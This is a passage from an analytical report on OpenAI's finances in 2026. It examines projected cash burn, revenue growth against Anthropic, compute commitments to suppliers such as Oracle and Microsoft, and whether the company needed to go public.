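The May projection then added $126 billion, and the July projection removed about a fifth of that. PYMNTS gives a figure for 2029 that would lower the first total to about $4 billion, which makes little difference to the overall change. In roughly eighteen months, OpenAI went from expecting to break even over this period to expecting to burn $278 billion.

Much of the increase in OpenAI's forecast cash burn came from decisions to buy more computing. Its revenue forecasts rose as well. In May, OpenAI reportedly expected a little over $280 billion of revenue in 2030, and by July it expected $350 billion. The revisions therefore don't necessarily mean that OpenAI is bad at forecasting. But it had raised its cash burn forecast substantially three times in little more than a year, so investors in May had reason not to treat the latest one as final.

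The July total also includes 2030. If OpenAI still expected positive cash flow that year, as it had a few months earlier, its expected burn before 2030 was more than $278 billion.

### The arithmetic behind $278 billion

The July presentation showed revenue rising from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. Revenue over the five years would total about $840 billion, according to 新浪网's *OpenAI预计2030年前累计烧钱逾2780亿美元，同期营收目标达3500亿* (2026). Computing and infrastructure would cost about $856 billion over the same period, about $16 billion more than OpenAI's entire revenue. For cumulative cash burn to reach $278 billion, everything else, including marketing and cash pay for staff, must use another $262 billion net.

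That $262 billion is 31% of the expected revenue. In 2025, sales, marketing and administration alone came to 56% of revenue, although some of that was share-based pay. The plan therefore relies on both the revenue forecast and a further assumption that OpenAI's other costs will grow much more slowly than its sales. That often happens as a company gets bigger.

The $262 billion is only the amount needed to make the totals balance. Stan explains that planned spending could rise while burn fell because partners finance much of the building work. If the $856 billion includes costs that partners will pay at first, OpenAI's own computing payments before 2031 will be lower, and its other outflows must exceed $262 billion to produce the same total.

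In February OpenAI told investors that it was aiming for a computing figure of about $600 billion by 2030. The July figure of $856 billion is 43% higher. Stan cautions that part of the increase may come from the definition, because the February figure covered "compute" and the July one "computing power and infrastructure". OpenAI's internal forecast early in the year was also higher than its public one, at $665 billion for training and running its models, and the July figure is 29% above that.

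Revenue and computing costs are each about three times as large as the expected burn, so a small percentage error in either changes the burn a lot. If revenue came in 5% below plan and all costs stayed the same, OpenAI would take in $42 billion less and burn $320 billion. A 10% shortfall would raise the burn to $362 billion, 30% more than planned, and 10% more revenue than planned would cut it to $194 billion.

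The plan depends especially on 2030, which accounts for 42% of the five years' revenue. If revenue that year reached only $280 billion, about what OpenAI was forecasting in the spring, the burn would rise by $70 billion to $348 billion. But OpenAI would probably notice slower growth before then and try to cut its spending. How much it could cut depends on its contracts. Some costs would fall automatically, since serving fewer customers takes fewer computers.

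### What OpenAI gets for the money

OpenAI defends the spending as a way to meet demand it cannot yet serve. "Demand for AI exceeds available compute supply today," it told Fortune in November 2025. If that is right, paying customers will use the new data centers, and spending less would mean turning business away.

The results give this argument some support. In 2025 revenue was 3.5 times its 2024 level, while the operating loss was 2.4 times as large. Counting share-based pay as an expense, OpenAI lost $2.37 for each dollar of revenue in 2024, $1.60 in 2025 and about $1.35 in the third quarter of 2026.

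Progress within 2026 was uneven, though. The adjusted operating margin fell from minus 122% in the first quarter to minus 150% in the second, then recovered to minus 109% in the third. Adjusted costs rose by about $4.1 billion in both the second and third quarters, while revenue rose by about $1 billion and then by $3.3 billion. The loss therefore grew even in the third quarter, when the margin improved, and it will keep growing until revenue rises by more dollars than costs do.

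A supporter of OpenAI could also point out that research accounts for nearly all of the loss. Research cost $8.6 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and without it the operating loss would have been $0.7 billion. On this view, OpenAI already has a business that nearly breaks even and is choosing to invest in a bigger one.

This view has a weak point, which is that OpenAI may never be able to stop spending on research. Customers can switch to a rival with a better model, so much of that spending is closer to a running cost than to a one-off investment.

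It is also unclear whether serving customers is becoming more profitable. 龙 reports a gross margin of 39% for the first quarter, up from 33% a year earlier and just short of the 40% that Rolfes wanted to see later in the year. But the audited accounts imply a margin of about 43% for all of 2025. Unless the two sets of documents define costs differently, the margin fell in early 2026.

A stronger objection is that Anthropic plans to burn much less cash relative to its revenue. In 2025 the two companies were burning cash at similar rates relative to revenue, according to Fortune. At the time, Anthropic expected to cut its burn to about a third of revenue in 2026 and 9% in 2027, while OpenAI expected 57% in both years. OpenAI's actual rate in the first quarter of 2026 was 65%. If Anthropic can grow faster while burning less, growth in this industry does not necessarily require heavy burn. 新浪网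 reports that OpenAI has also cut its prices sharply to win business customers, which a company with more demand than it can serve would not normally need to do. Cheaper computing might explain some of the cuts, but competition clearly explains others.

### The comparison with Amazon and Uber

Amazon was losing money when it went public in 1997, and defenders of companies that list at a loss often cite it. Nolan raises the comparison and notes as its main limit that Amazon was not burning billions of dollars a year at the time. Amazon could also collect money from shoppers before it had to pay its suppliers, so growth brought in cash. OpenAI gets some of this benefit from customers who pay in advance, but its computing bills are far larger.

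Uber is closer in scale. It lost about $8.5 billion in 2019, the year it listed, and later became profitable. In the first quarter of 2026 alone, OpenAI's operating loss was larger than that. Uber could also reduce its losses fairly directly, by cutting its heavy spending on discounts for riders and bonuses for drivers. OpenAI could raise its prices or train fewer models, but either would make it easier for Anthropic and the makers of cheap open-weight models to take its customers.

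Both examples also come from companies that survived. They show that a company can lose money for years and still be a good investment, but investors can't use them to estimate how often such companies succeed, because people rarely mention the ones that ran out of money.

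## Whether OpenAI's growth was disappointing

Heavy losses are easier to defend when revenue is growing fast, but Bowman argued that OpenAI's growth had disappointed investors. He was right that the company had missed its own targets and was growing more slowly than Anthropic. Still, OpenAI's revenue was on course to roughly double in a year. Its growth sped up a great deal over the summer, then stalled in October and November.

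### The missed targets

The *Wall Street Journal* published its report on 27 April 2026, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. According to Rolfes's account of the report, OpenAI missed monthly revenue targets in 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) supports that account. ChatGPT had also missed a goal of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, and OpenAI still had trouble keeping subscribers. The Decoder notes that The Information had already reported the slow user growth.

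The *Journal* did not disclose how large the revenue misses were, and a 2% miss would be much less serious than a 30% miss. Gene Munster, an analyst and investor, said it was also unclear whether OpenAI had missed its ordinary projections or more ambitious stretch targets (Roytburg, 2026, *OpenAI’s bad week misses the point, says tech analyst Gene Munster*). His firm owned a stake in OpenAI, which gave him a reason to play down the news, but he was right that the reporting left this unclear. The user shortfall is easier to estimate. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in March, so three months after the deadline it was still up to 10% short of its target.

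OpenAI's replies did not settle whether its growth was disappointing. Michael West Media's *OpenAI falls short of revenue, user targets* (2026) reports that Altman and Friar said in a joint denial that they were "totally aligned" on buying as much computing power as they could. Their statement addressed the claim that they disagreed about spending, but not the missed targets. Creative Collaboration's *OpenAI says it is “firing on all cylinders”* (2026) quotes the company's other reply in its title, but nobody could check that reply against a number.

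Technology shares fell the next day. By mid-afternoon in New York, the technology-heavy Nasdaq was down more than 1% from a record high, Roytburg reported. Oracle had lost about 5% and CoreWeave 7%, and SoftBank had dropped nearly 10% in Tokyo. Oracle and CoreWeave rent computers to OpenAI, and SoftBank owns a large share of it. Their investors probably worried less about a few months of slow sales than about whether OpenAI could pay its future bills.

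### How fast a 17% rise is

Bowman's main figure for OpenAI's growth was a 17% rise in annualized revenue since the start of the year, to $25 billion in March. That puts January's figure at about $21.4 billion. If annualized revenue rose steadily over the first quarter, OpenAI would have taken in about $5.8 billion, close to the $5.7 billion it reported to shareholders.

The 17% rise in revenue covers only part of a year, so it is less modest than it sounds for a company that wants a $1 trillion valuation. If it took three months, growth at the same pace would be 87% a year (1.17⁴ = 1.87). If it took two months, it would be 157% a year (1.17⁶ = 2.57). Two months is possible because a figure published in March may describe the end of February.

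The second quarter suggests that the lower rate was closer to the truth. Revenue grew 17% from the first quarter according to *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿* (孙, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, and 18% according to *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元* (杨, 2026). Those rates compound to 87% and 94% a year.

Roytburg argues that OpenAI's planned computing spending of about $600 billion makes sense only if its revenue roughly doubles every year. In the first half of 2026 revenue was growing slightly more slowly than that, at 87% a year. Growth had also slowed sharply. Revenue in 2025 was 3.5 times the 2024 figure, and at 87% a year it would take two years to grow that much again. So the growth was disappointing, but only by the standard of OpenAI's own plans and recent past. Very few companies with $25 billion of revenue grow by 87% a year, and a reader who saw only the "17%" could easily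 have thought that OpenAI was growing like an ordinary software company.

### The comparison with Anthropic

Bowman's claim that Anthropic was growing faster had better support. In May, Anthropic told investors that it had revenue of $4.8 billion in the first quarter and expected $10.9 billion in the second, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $900B Valuation Bid Makes More Sense Now*. It also expected its first operating profit, of $559 million before share-based pay. OpenAI's first-quarter revenue was about a fifth higher than Anthropic's, but OpenAI was about to fall far behind.

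Anthropic then beat its forecast. Fortune (2026) reported preliminary second-quarter revenue of more than $11.5 billion, up from $787 million a year earlier, and first-quarter revenue of $4.73 billion. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) gives the first-half total from the company's S-1. Subtracting the first quarter from that total leaves about $11.6 billion for the second.

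But the two companies count revenue differently. Both sell some of their models through cloud providers, such as Amazon and Microsoft, which keep part of what customers pay. When a customer spends $100 on Claude through one of these providers, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and lists the provider's cut as a sales and marketing cost. When a customer spends $100 on OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud service, OpenAI records only its own share. In March, The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO* reported that this share was 20%, or $20.

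Both methods can be legitimate. Under accounting rules, the right method depends on which company controls the service and is responsible for delivering it. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, says in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) that two companies with the same business model can reach different answers. The choice makes Anthropic look bigger, but a source familiar with its finances told Axios that recording only its own share would lower its revenue by just 6% to 10%. The table applies that range to each quarter of 2026, although the true reduction may have varied by quarter.

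| Quarter of 2026 | OpenAI revenue, $ billion | Anthropic revenue as reported, $ billion | Anthropic revenue minus 6% to 10%, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5.7 | 4.7 | 4.3–4.4 |
| Second | about 6.7 | about 11.6 | 10.4–10.9 |
| Third | 10.0 | 17.0 | 15.3–15.9 |

After the adjustment, Anthropic still sold more than one and a half times as much as OpenAI in the second and third quarters.

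One could instead adjust OpenAI's figures upward. If OpenAI recorded Azure sales of its models in full, its revenue would rise by $4 for every $1 it now books from them, on the March terms. To close the third-quarter gap of $7 billion this way, OpenAI would need to be booking about $1.75 billion a quarter from Azure, which would mean Microsoft's customers were spending nearly $9 billion a quarter on OpenAI's models. That is hard to believe, because OpenAI's entire recorded revenue from businesses was only about $5 billion that quarter. The difference in accounting therefore exaggerates the gap somewhat, but there would still be a gap without it.

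Anthropic's advantage in percentage growth did not last. Its revenue rose about 47% in the third quarter, after more than 140% in the second, while OpenAI's rose nearly 50%, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). In dollars, Anthropic still pulled further ahead, adding about $5.4 billion in quarterly revenue while OpenAI added $3.3 billion. But Collins (2026) observed in *Anthropic, First Read* that Anthropic's dollar increase was smaller than the previous quarter's for the first time.

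### Coding and business customers

Anthropic took the lead by selling to businesses, especially software developers. Its models were expensive, but Rolfes argued in Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) that they could still cost less per successfully completed task. A model that gets the answer right the first time saves the cost of rerunning the request and paying someone to check the work. If Rolfes is right, OpenAI could not win these customers back just by charging less.

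Munster thought OpenAI was already winning them back. In April he told Roytburg that serious developers were using Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, rather than Anthropic's products. On this view, the weak sales at the start of the year still reflected the period before Codex improved. Nolan's report that rapid adoption of Codex had helped first-quarter revenue gave this view some early support. The second-quarter figures gave it little support, since OpenAI grew by 17% or 18% while Anthropic more than doubled.

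The third quarter fits his argument much better. According to 孙, OpenAI put more resources into Codex and dropped other projects, including a video app. Friar said on 10 November that business revenue had doubled from the previous quarter, consumer revenue had grown 20%, and each now made up about half of the total. If each half was $5 billion in the third quarter, second-quarter revenue was $2.5 billion from businesses and about $4.2 billion from consumers, matching the $6.7 billion total OpenAI had reported. Businesses therefore supplied about three-quarters of the revenue growth.

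Even so, OpenAI was still far behind Anthropic among business customers. Anthropic makes most of its money from businesses and took in $17 billion that quarter, so its lead among those customers was much larger than its lead in total revenue. OpenAI's price cuts also make it harder to tell how much of its new business came from better products. 杨 also reports Friar saying that a contract with Microsoft had tied OpenAI to Azure, and that sales through other cloud providers should be a strong source of growth in 2027. This forecast is plausible, since Anthropic had grown quickly by selling through several clouds.

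### ChatGPT's users and the advertising business

OpenAI's other reply to doubts about growth was advertising, which could earn money from the large majority of ChatGPT users, who pay nothing. The ad business reached $1 billion of annualized revenue by the end of August, less than 200 days after it started, according to 孙. It reached $3 billion by early December, according to 박's *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (2026). That growth was very fast, but ads were still only about 6% of OpenAI's annualized revenue.

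The audience for those ads was also growing, though it reached one billion users seven months later than planned. On 30 July, *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (Hess, 2026) cited internal data showing that ChatGPT was close to the target it had missed in December. The next day OpenAI said it had passed one billion active users (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). In September it raised the figure to 1.2 billion a week.

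In early December, people on social media began to question that number, pointing to a footnote in *How People Use ChatGPT*, a study that OpenAI researchers and academics published in September 2025. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026), the researchers counted logged-in users by account and logged-out users by cookie, a small file that a website stores in a browser. Someone with two accounts counts twice, and so does someone who uses ChatGPT on both a phone and a laptop without logging in. The researchers acknowledged that the count could exceed the number of real people.

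This is a fair reason not to read "1.2 billion users" as 1.2 billion people, but a weaker reason to doubt that ChatGPT was growing. If 10% of the count were duplicates every month, the growth rate would be unaffected. It would be wrong if OpenAI had changed its counting method, for example by starting to include people who do not log in. Radar Digital reports that it is unclear when OpenAI began to include them in its public figures. It also found no proof of deliberate manipulation and no reliable estimate of how many separate people use ChatGPT.

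A similar problem affects the number of paying customers. The 100 million paid plans OpenAI announced can't be compared directly with the 50 million it had in February, because the February figure counted only consumers, while the new one includes businesses (Kowalski, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paid Plans*). The Information's figures are a better guide to recent growth. They show nearly 100 million paying users in the third quarter, about 22 million more than in the previous quarter, a rise of more than 25%. OpenAI was therefore gaining subscribers quickly, even if their number had not doubled since February.

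For investors, these counts matter less than revenue, and OpenAI seems to have come to the same view. Bloomberg reported in December that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had told staff to prioritize a measure of the present value of future revenue and give less weight to the number of active users.

### From $25 billion to $50 billion, and then no growth

By the end of September OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion, twice Bowman's March figure. Third-quarter revenue of $10 billion averages out to $40 billion a year, so the annualized figure must have climbed steeply during the quarter to reach $50 billion. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* credited demand for newer models and business products, and called the result a rebound from slower growth.

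The rebound was short. On 3 December the *Journal* reported that annualized revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) puts that about 20% below the company's internal expectations, which implies a target of roughly $62 billion. Unlike in April, the *Journal* gave the size of the miss, but according to 박, the 20% figure came from a single source. It is also unclear whether the target was for the end of November or the end of the year, in which case OpenAI still had a month left.

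The *Journal*'s sources mainly blamed the poor reception of OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2. One early tester wrote that he "genuinely hated" parts of it and preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding, although he praised GPT-6.2's ability to operate a computer. According to *OpenAI Trails Its Own Q4 Revenue Target by 20% as GPT-6.2 Stumbles* (Faisal, 2026), consumers and businesses both spent less than OpenAI had expected in October and November.

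OpenAI's own prices may also have contributed to the stall. On 30 September, just as growth stopped, it released GPT-6.1 Sol, which matched its GPT-6 Astra model on a test of complex coding tasks at about a fifth of the cost per task. A customer who switched to the cheaper model would have to do about five times as much work to spend the same amount. This explanation appears in none of the reports, so it is only a possibility. If it is right, the stall is less worrying than a loss of customers would be, because people often find more uses for models when they become cheaper.

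The growth of advertising makes the stall look slightly worse. Annualized advertising revenue was about $2 billion higher in early December than at the end of August, and some of that increase probably came after September. If the total stayed flat, revenue from everything else must have fallen a little, although "about $50 billion" may be too imprecise to show a change of that size.

Annualized revenue is also an imprecise measure. The Decoder reported in March that OpenAI calculated it by multiplying four weeks of revenue by 13. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) describes a method that combines active subscriptions with a projection from customers' recent usage. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates the figure. With either method, a few unusual weeks can change the result by billions of dollars. Businesses probably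 used the models less around Thanksgiving in late November, which might hide a little growth but is very unlikely to hide a full quarter's worth.

OpenAI replied that it was in the "very early stages" of realizing the technology's economic potential, and pointed to advertising, cybersecurity products and the doubling of its business revenue. That doubling happened in the third quarter, so it is not evidence against a report about October and November. Similarly, in her interview of 10 November, Friar described growth of nearly 50% when, by the *Journal*'s account, revenue had already been flat for about six weeks. This was not improper, because companies normally report on the last full quarter.

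Technology shares fell again on 4 December, with Nvidia down 8% and CoreWeave down 12%. This drop is harder to interpret than April's because Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had faced a damaging Senate hearing the day before.

OpenAI's growth after March counts partly against Bowman, even with the stall. If the 17% rise took three months, continued growth at that rate would have brought annualized revenue to about $38 billion by the end of November. If it took two months, revenue would have reached about $51 billion. The actual figure was $50 billion, far above the first estimate and very close to the second. By September it was clear that the slowdown seen in May was not permanent, but by November it was also clear that growth had not fully recovered.

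The stall hardly affects 2026 revenue. If annualized revenue stays at $50 billion through December, OpenAI will take in about $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter and $35 billion over the year. That would be about 2.7 times its 2025 revenue and close to the $36 billion it projected in July.

The stall matters much more for 2027, because OpenAI starts the year from a lower level. It was reportedly forecasting revenue of $105 billion for that year, three times the likely figure for 2026, on the way to $350 billion in 2030. If it begins 2027 at $50 billion of annualized revenue and grows at a steady rate, it has to reach about $190 billion by the end of the year to take in $105 billion. That requires growth of about 40% every quarter, which it managed only once in the first three quarters of 2026. If it started from its target of about $62 billion, 27% a quarter would be enough. Advertising cannot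 fill much of the gap soon. Even if ad revenue tripled again, it would add only $6 billion of the $140 billion increase in annualized revenue that OpenAI needs.

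## Compute commitments, funding and the need to list

OpenAI needs such steep growth in 2027 partly because its computing bills will rise whether or not its sales do. It has committed to renting computers and buying chips for years ahead, in amounts it chose when it expected very fast growth. Rolfes based his April note on this mismatch between fixed payments and uncertain revenue, which he called "manageable when growth accelerates" and "existential when it does not".

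Suppose a company expects $100 billion of revenue. It signs contracts for $70 billion of computing and plans to spend $20 billion on everything else, leaving a surplus of $10 billion. Revenue then comes in 30% lower. If the company can cut its computing by 30% too, it still has a surplus of $1 billion, but if it has to pay for all the computing it ordered, it burns $20 billion.

OpenAI's spending rose sharply in the second half of 2026. According to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), the company was on track to burn 80% more than the $25 billion it had forecast early in the year. Revenue was close to its July projection, so the extra burn came from higher spending rather than the revenue shortfall Rolfes feared. But OpenAI was entering 2027 with much higher costs and revenue that had stopped growing.

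Anthropic depended much less on its forecasts being right. Rolfes put its infrastructure obligations at roughly $96 billion, about a twelfth of OpenAI's, and its annualized revenue at about $30 billion. By his April figures, Anthropic had promised to spend about three times its annualized revenue, compared with about 46 times for OpenAI. Smaller commitments are safer if demand disappoints, but they can leave a company short of computing capacity if demand is strong.

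### The totals in circulation

Published totals for OpenAI's commitments range from about $600 billion to $1.4 trillion. They cover different numbers of years, and some include plans as well as contracts. The Statesman's *Explained* gives the largest, a $1.4 trillion "roadmap" for building data centers over eight years. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) cites The Information's count of more than $665 billion in chip and data center commitments. Rolfes's $1.15 trillion comes from venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz's November 2025 tally of supplier deals for 2025 to 2035.

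| Total | Date | Years covered | What it counts | Average per year | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.4 trillion | Mid-2026 | Eight years | Planned data centers | $175 billion | The Statesman |
| $1.15 trillion | November 2025 | 2025–2035 | Deals with seven suppliers | $105 billion | Rolfes |
| $856 billion | July 2026 | 2026–2030 | Projected spending on computing and infrastructure | $171 billion | Stan |
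| More than $665 billion | First quarter of 2026 | Not given | Chip and data center commitments | Unknown | Deutscher |
| About $600 billion | February 2026 | To 2030 | Target for computing spending | About $120 billion | Stan |

The $1.4 trillion and $856 billion figures cover different periods and imply almost the same spending per year. Neither is an amount that OpenAI owes. The first is the cost of what the company hopes to build over eight years, so it isn't directly comparable with one year's revenue, and partners may pay for much of it. The second is the projection in the July presentation that Stan covered, and OpenAI can still change its plans.

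The $665 billion total is probably the best guide to what OpenAI has committed to spend, because the company gave it to its own shareholders. But early in 2026, OpenAI's internal forecast of spending on training and running its models was also $665 billion. Signed commitments and expected spending would match that closely only by chance, so one of the two figures may be mislabeled.

### PitchBook's list of suppliers

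Rolfes's note includes a chart of the obligations by supplier. The amounts add up to $1.25 trillion, $100 billion more than the total in his text.

| Supplier | What OpenAI gets | Amount, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Chips | 350 |
| Oracle | Rented computing | 300 |
| Microsoft | Rented computing | 250 |
| Amazon | Rented computing | 138 |
| Nvidia | Chips | 100 |
| AMD | Chips | 90 |
| CoreWeave | Rented computing | 22.4 |
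| Total | | 1,250.4 |

The difference almost certainly comes from OpenAI's contract with Amazon, which Rolfes says elsewhere in the note had recently been expanded by $100 billion. Tunguz made his tally before that expansion, so Rolfes seems to have updated the chart but left the old total in the text.

The Nvidia entry is a bigger problem because it lists money OpenAI would receive as money it has to pay. In September 2025 Nvidia said it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems. OpenAI would have to pay for the systems, but the $100 billion is not their price. A separate entry for all the Nvidia hardware OpenAI uses would also count some of it twice, because Oracle, Microsoft and other cloud companies buy Nvidia chips and rent them to OpenAI.

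Without the Nvidia entry, the chart adds up to $1.15 trillion. So Rolfes's headline figure is about right for the deals on his list, but only because two $100 billion errors cancel out.

### Which commitments are binding

Rolfes writes that the commitments "do not flex downward", but he gives no contract terms. The announcements he cites suggest that some deals are firmer than others. OpenAI announced a "strategic collaboration" with Broadcom and a "strategic partnership" with Nvidia. Companies often use such language before they have agreed on prices and placed orders. His source for Oracle describes a signed contract, although it too relies on a press report.

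OpenAI's own total also suggests that the company could still walk away from several hundred billion dollars of the spending that Rolfes treats as fixed. The $665 billion it disclosed to shareholders is little more than half the sum of Rolfes's chart. The four deals for rented computing come to $710 billion, fairly close to the disclosed total, and the three chip deals come to $540 billion, fairly close to the gap. One would expect this if the cloud contracts were binding and most of the chip deals were still plans. The match is only rough, though, and Deutscher describes the $665 billion as including some chips.

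Even signed contracts can change. If OpenAI were running out of money, Oracle and CoreWeave might accept smaller or later payments rather than lose a very large customer. Whether they could afford to do so would depend on why OpenAI was in trouble. If it had lost its customers to Anthropic, the suppliers could rent the spare computers to Anthropic, which would need more of them. But if demand for AI in general had disappointed, the suppliers would struggle to rent them out.

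In early December The Information reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates. Suppliers have less reason to release a customer from an expensive contract when that customer is hard to replace. Falling prices would also hurt OpenAI if its contracts don't adjust to the market, because competitors could rent new computers for less while OpenAI kept paying the rates it agreed to in 2025. Outsiders have not seen whether the contracts adjust, or many of their other terms.

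### One year of payments to Oracle

Rolfes wrote that OpenAI's contract with Oracle requires payments of $60 billion a year from 2027, while his chart estimates OpenAI's net revenue for that year at $53 billion. On those numbers, the Oracle payments alone would exceed OpenAI's net revenue by $7 billion.

The $60 billion figure is less reliable than it looks. Rolfes took it from a web page by a company called IntuitionLabs, and it equals $300 billion divided by five years. Oracle has to build the data centers before OpenAI can use them, and customers generally start paying as capacity becomes available. OpenAI's bill for 2027 is therefore likely to be below that average, and later bills above it.

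OpenAI's more recent forecasts support this. The company expects about $35 billion of revenue and $45 billion of cash burn in 2026, which implies roughly $80 billion of spending. For 2027 it expects $105 billion of revenue and $40 billion of burn, which implies about $145 billion. If $60 billion of the $65 billion increase went to Oracle, only $5 billion would be left to cover increases in all other costs, including the enlarged Amazon contract. OpenAI could manage that only by spending much less elsewhere.

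The revenue estimate of $53 billion now looks low but not unreasonable. OpenAI's annualized revenue had reached about $50 billion by September and then stalled. The table shows the effect of a $60 billion payment at different growth rates, starting from fourth-quarter revenue of $12.5 billion.

| Growth in 2027 | Revenue in 2027, $ billion | Oracle's share of revenue | Left for everything else, $ billion |
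|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 120% | –10 |
| Rolfes's estimate | 53 | 113% | –7 |
| 10% a quarter | 64 | 94% | 4 |
| OpenAI's forecast | 105 | 57% | 45 |

Rolfes's comparison therefore holds only if OpenAI's growth almost stops. That looked very pessimistic in April, but after October and November investors had to at least consider it. Even on OpenAI's own forecast, one supplier could take more than half of its revenue.

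### The cap on payments to Microsoft

OpenAI also pays Microsoft a share of its revenue, separately from what it pays to rent Microsoft's computers. In April 2026 the two companies agreed to cap these payments at $38 billion through 2030. Morningstar's *OpenAI is going public as the worst value among its peers*, which summarizes PitchBook's research, estimates that the cap saves OpenAI $70 billion to $97 billion and concludes that without it, positive free cash flow "is not possible".

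The estimated saving implies that OpenAI would otherwise have paid Microsoft between $108 billion and $135 billion, or 13% to 16% of the roughly $840 billion of revenue that OpenAI projected in July for 2026 to 2030. The cap reduces that share to less than 5%. PitchBook probably assumed lower revenue than OpenAI does, in which case the saving would be larger if OpenAI met its own forecast.

The cap saves OpenAI the most in later years. At a rate of 13% to 16%, OpenAI would reach the $38 billion cap after earning about $240 billion to $295 billion, which on its own forecasts would happen around 2028. It would then keep all further revenue until the end of 2030. If revenue falls well short, OpenAI reaches the cap later or not at all, and saves much less. The agreement therefore does little to protect OpenAI in the situation that worries Rolfes most, when revenue disappoints and it still owes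 its computing bills.

PitchBook's claim that positive cash flow is impossible without the cap is harder to assess. OpenAI's forecast from early 2026, which seems to predate the agreement, already showed positive cash flow of $39 billion in 2030, on revenue of about $280 billion. A share of 13% to 16% of that revenue is $36 billion to $45 billion, about as much as the entire surplus. If OpenAI had already assumed that Microsoft would accept less, PitchBook may well be right. If OpenAI had assumed the old terms, it expected a surplus without any cap, and PitchBook's claim depends on a more pessimistic view of the rest of the business.

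PitchBook takes a gloomier view. Morningstar reports that, judging by first-quarter results, OpenAI was on course to lose $10 billion to $30 billion in 2030 even with the new terms. If so, OpenAI would need the cap to reach positive cash flow, but the cap would be far from enough. OpenAI's projections also got worse after the agreement. In May its projected cash burn through 2030 was about $126 billion higher than the early-2026 figures implied, so new spending had more than offset whatever it saved on Microsoft.

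Morningstar also points out that the agreement has an end date, and that its most important provisions "haven't been written". In May, investors did not know what OpenAI would owe Microsoft after 2030. OpenAI did not expect to generate cash before that year, so a shareholder's return would depend mostly on what happened later.

### Whether OpenAI needed the cash from a listing

Bowman thought OpenAI was listing from weakness, which seems plausible given the size of its commitments. The $60 billion it reportedly hoped to raise would cover 16 months of cash burn at the 2026 rate, but only 22% of the $278 billion in burn it expected through 2030. In 2028, when burn peaks at $85 billion in the early-2026 forecast, $60 billion would last less than nine months.

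Besides raising money through the IPO, a listing would have met the condition on $35 billion of Amazon's investment, unless OpenAI had already reached the technological milestone. A listed company can also sell more shares later or use them to buy other companies. These are good reasons to go public at some point, but they do not show that OpenAI had to do so in 2026.

The $122 billion funding round in March gave OpenAI a good deal of time. In the spring, OpenAI forecast that it would burn $25 billion in 2026 and $57 billion in 2027, a total of $82 billion. If all of the $122 billion arrived, the money would last until about the middle of 2028, even if OpenAI had no other savings. Without Amazon's conditional $35 billion, it would run out in the first weeks of 2028. The forecasts and the terms of the round were both public by May, so the writers who warned investors could have made this calculation.

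By December, OpenAI's cash burn for 2026 looked much higher, at $45 billion, but the time until its money would run out had hardly changed. The Information reports that OpenAI now expected to burn $40 billion in 2027, bringing the two-year total to $85 billion, only $3 billion more than the earlier forecast. OpenAI had spent money sooner than planned and was promising to spend less later.

*OpenAI账面超千亿现金，照现在的烧钱速度还能撑多久？* (2026), an AI-written article on Sina Finance, cites a 2 December report by the Chinese news service Cailian Press that OpenAI still had more than $100 billion in cash at the end of September. This is weak sourcing for an important number, but the number fits the other figures if most of the March money had arrived by that date. The article estimates that the cash would last a little over two years if burn continued at its late-2026 pace.

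A more careful estimate has the money running out slightly earlier. OpenAI had probably burned $15 billion to $28 billion by the end of September, which leaves $17 billion to $30 billion of expected burn for the fourth quarter. Starting from $100 billion and adding the $11 billion raised in November, it would begin 2027 with $81 billion to $94 billion and end that year with $41 billion to $54 billion. If it then burned $85 billion in 2028, it would run out of money between June and August.

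That estimate depends heavily on the forecast of $105 billion of revenue in 2027. If revenue instead grew 10% a quarter, it would reach about $64 billion that year. With unchanged costs, OpenAI would burn about $81 billion and have almost no cash left by the end of 2027. It would probably cut some spending first, but the example shows why Rolfes's mismatch matters, because a company with more than $100 billion in cash could still need new money within about a year.

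OpenAI could also borrow. It reported no debt at the end of March, as Dina noted, though lenders would look closely at its computing contracts before lending much. The need for cash did not force OpenAI to list in 2026, but its plans require a great deal of outside money by 2028 at the latest, and a listing is the most obvious way to raise it.

### Altman, Friar and the delay

According to Rolfes, the reported disagreement between Altman and Friar was about whether OpenAI could pay for its computing contracts if its growth did not pick up again. Rolfes thought Friar was "asking the right question". When Altman and Friar jointly denied the disagreement in April, they did not explain how OpenAI would pay for the computing.

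Friar's reported view of the IPO followed from the same concern. *OpenAI’s trillion-dollar question* (Mawson, 2026) cites the research firm Zacks, which cites Reuters, for her remark that OpenAI needed to stabilize its finances before it went public. The remark is third-hand, but it fits what she later told staff. It doesn't fit well with the idea of a forced listing, because a company that was running out of money would list in order to stabilize its finances. Friar apparently wanted to stabilize them first, which a company can do only if it can get money elsewhere.

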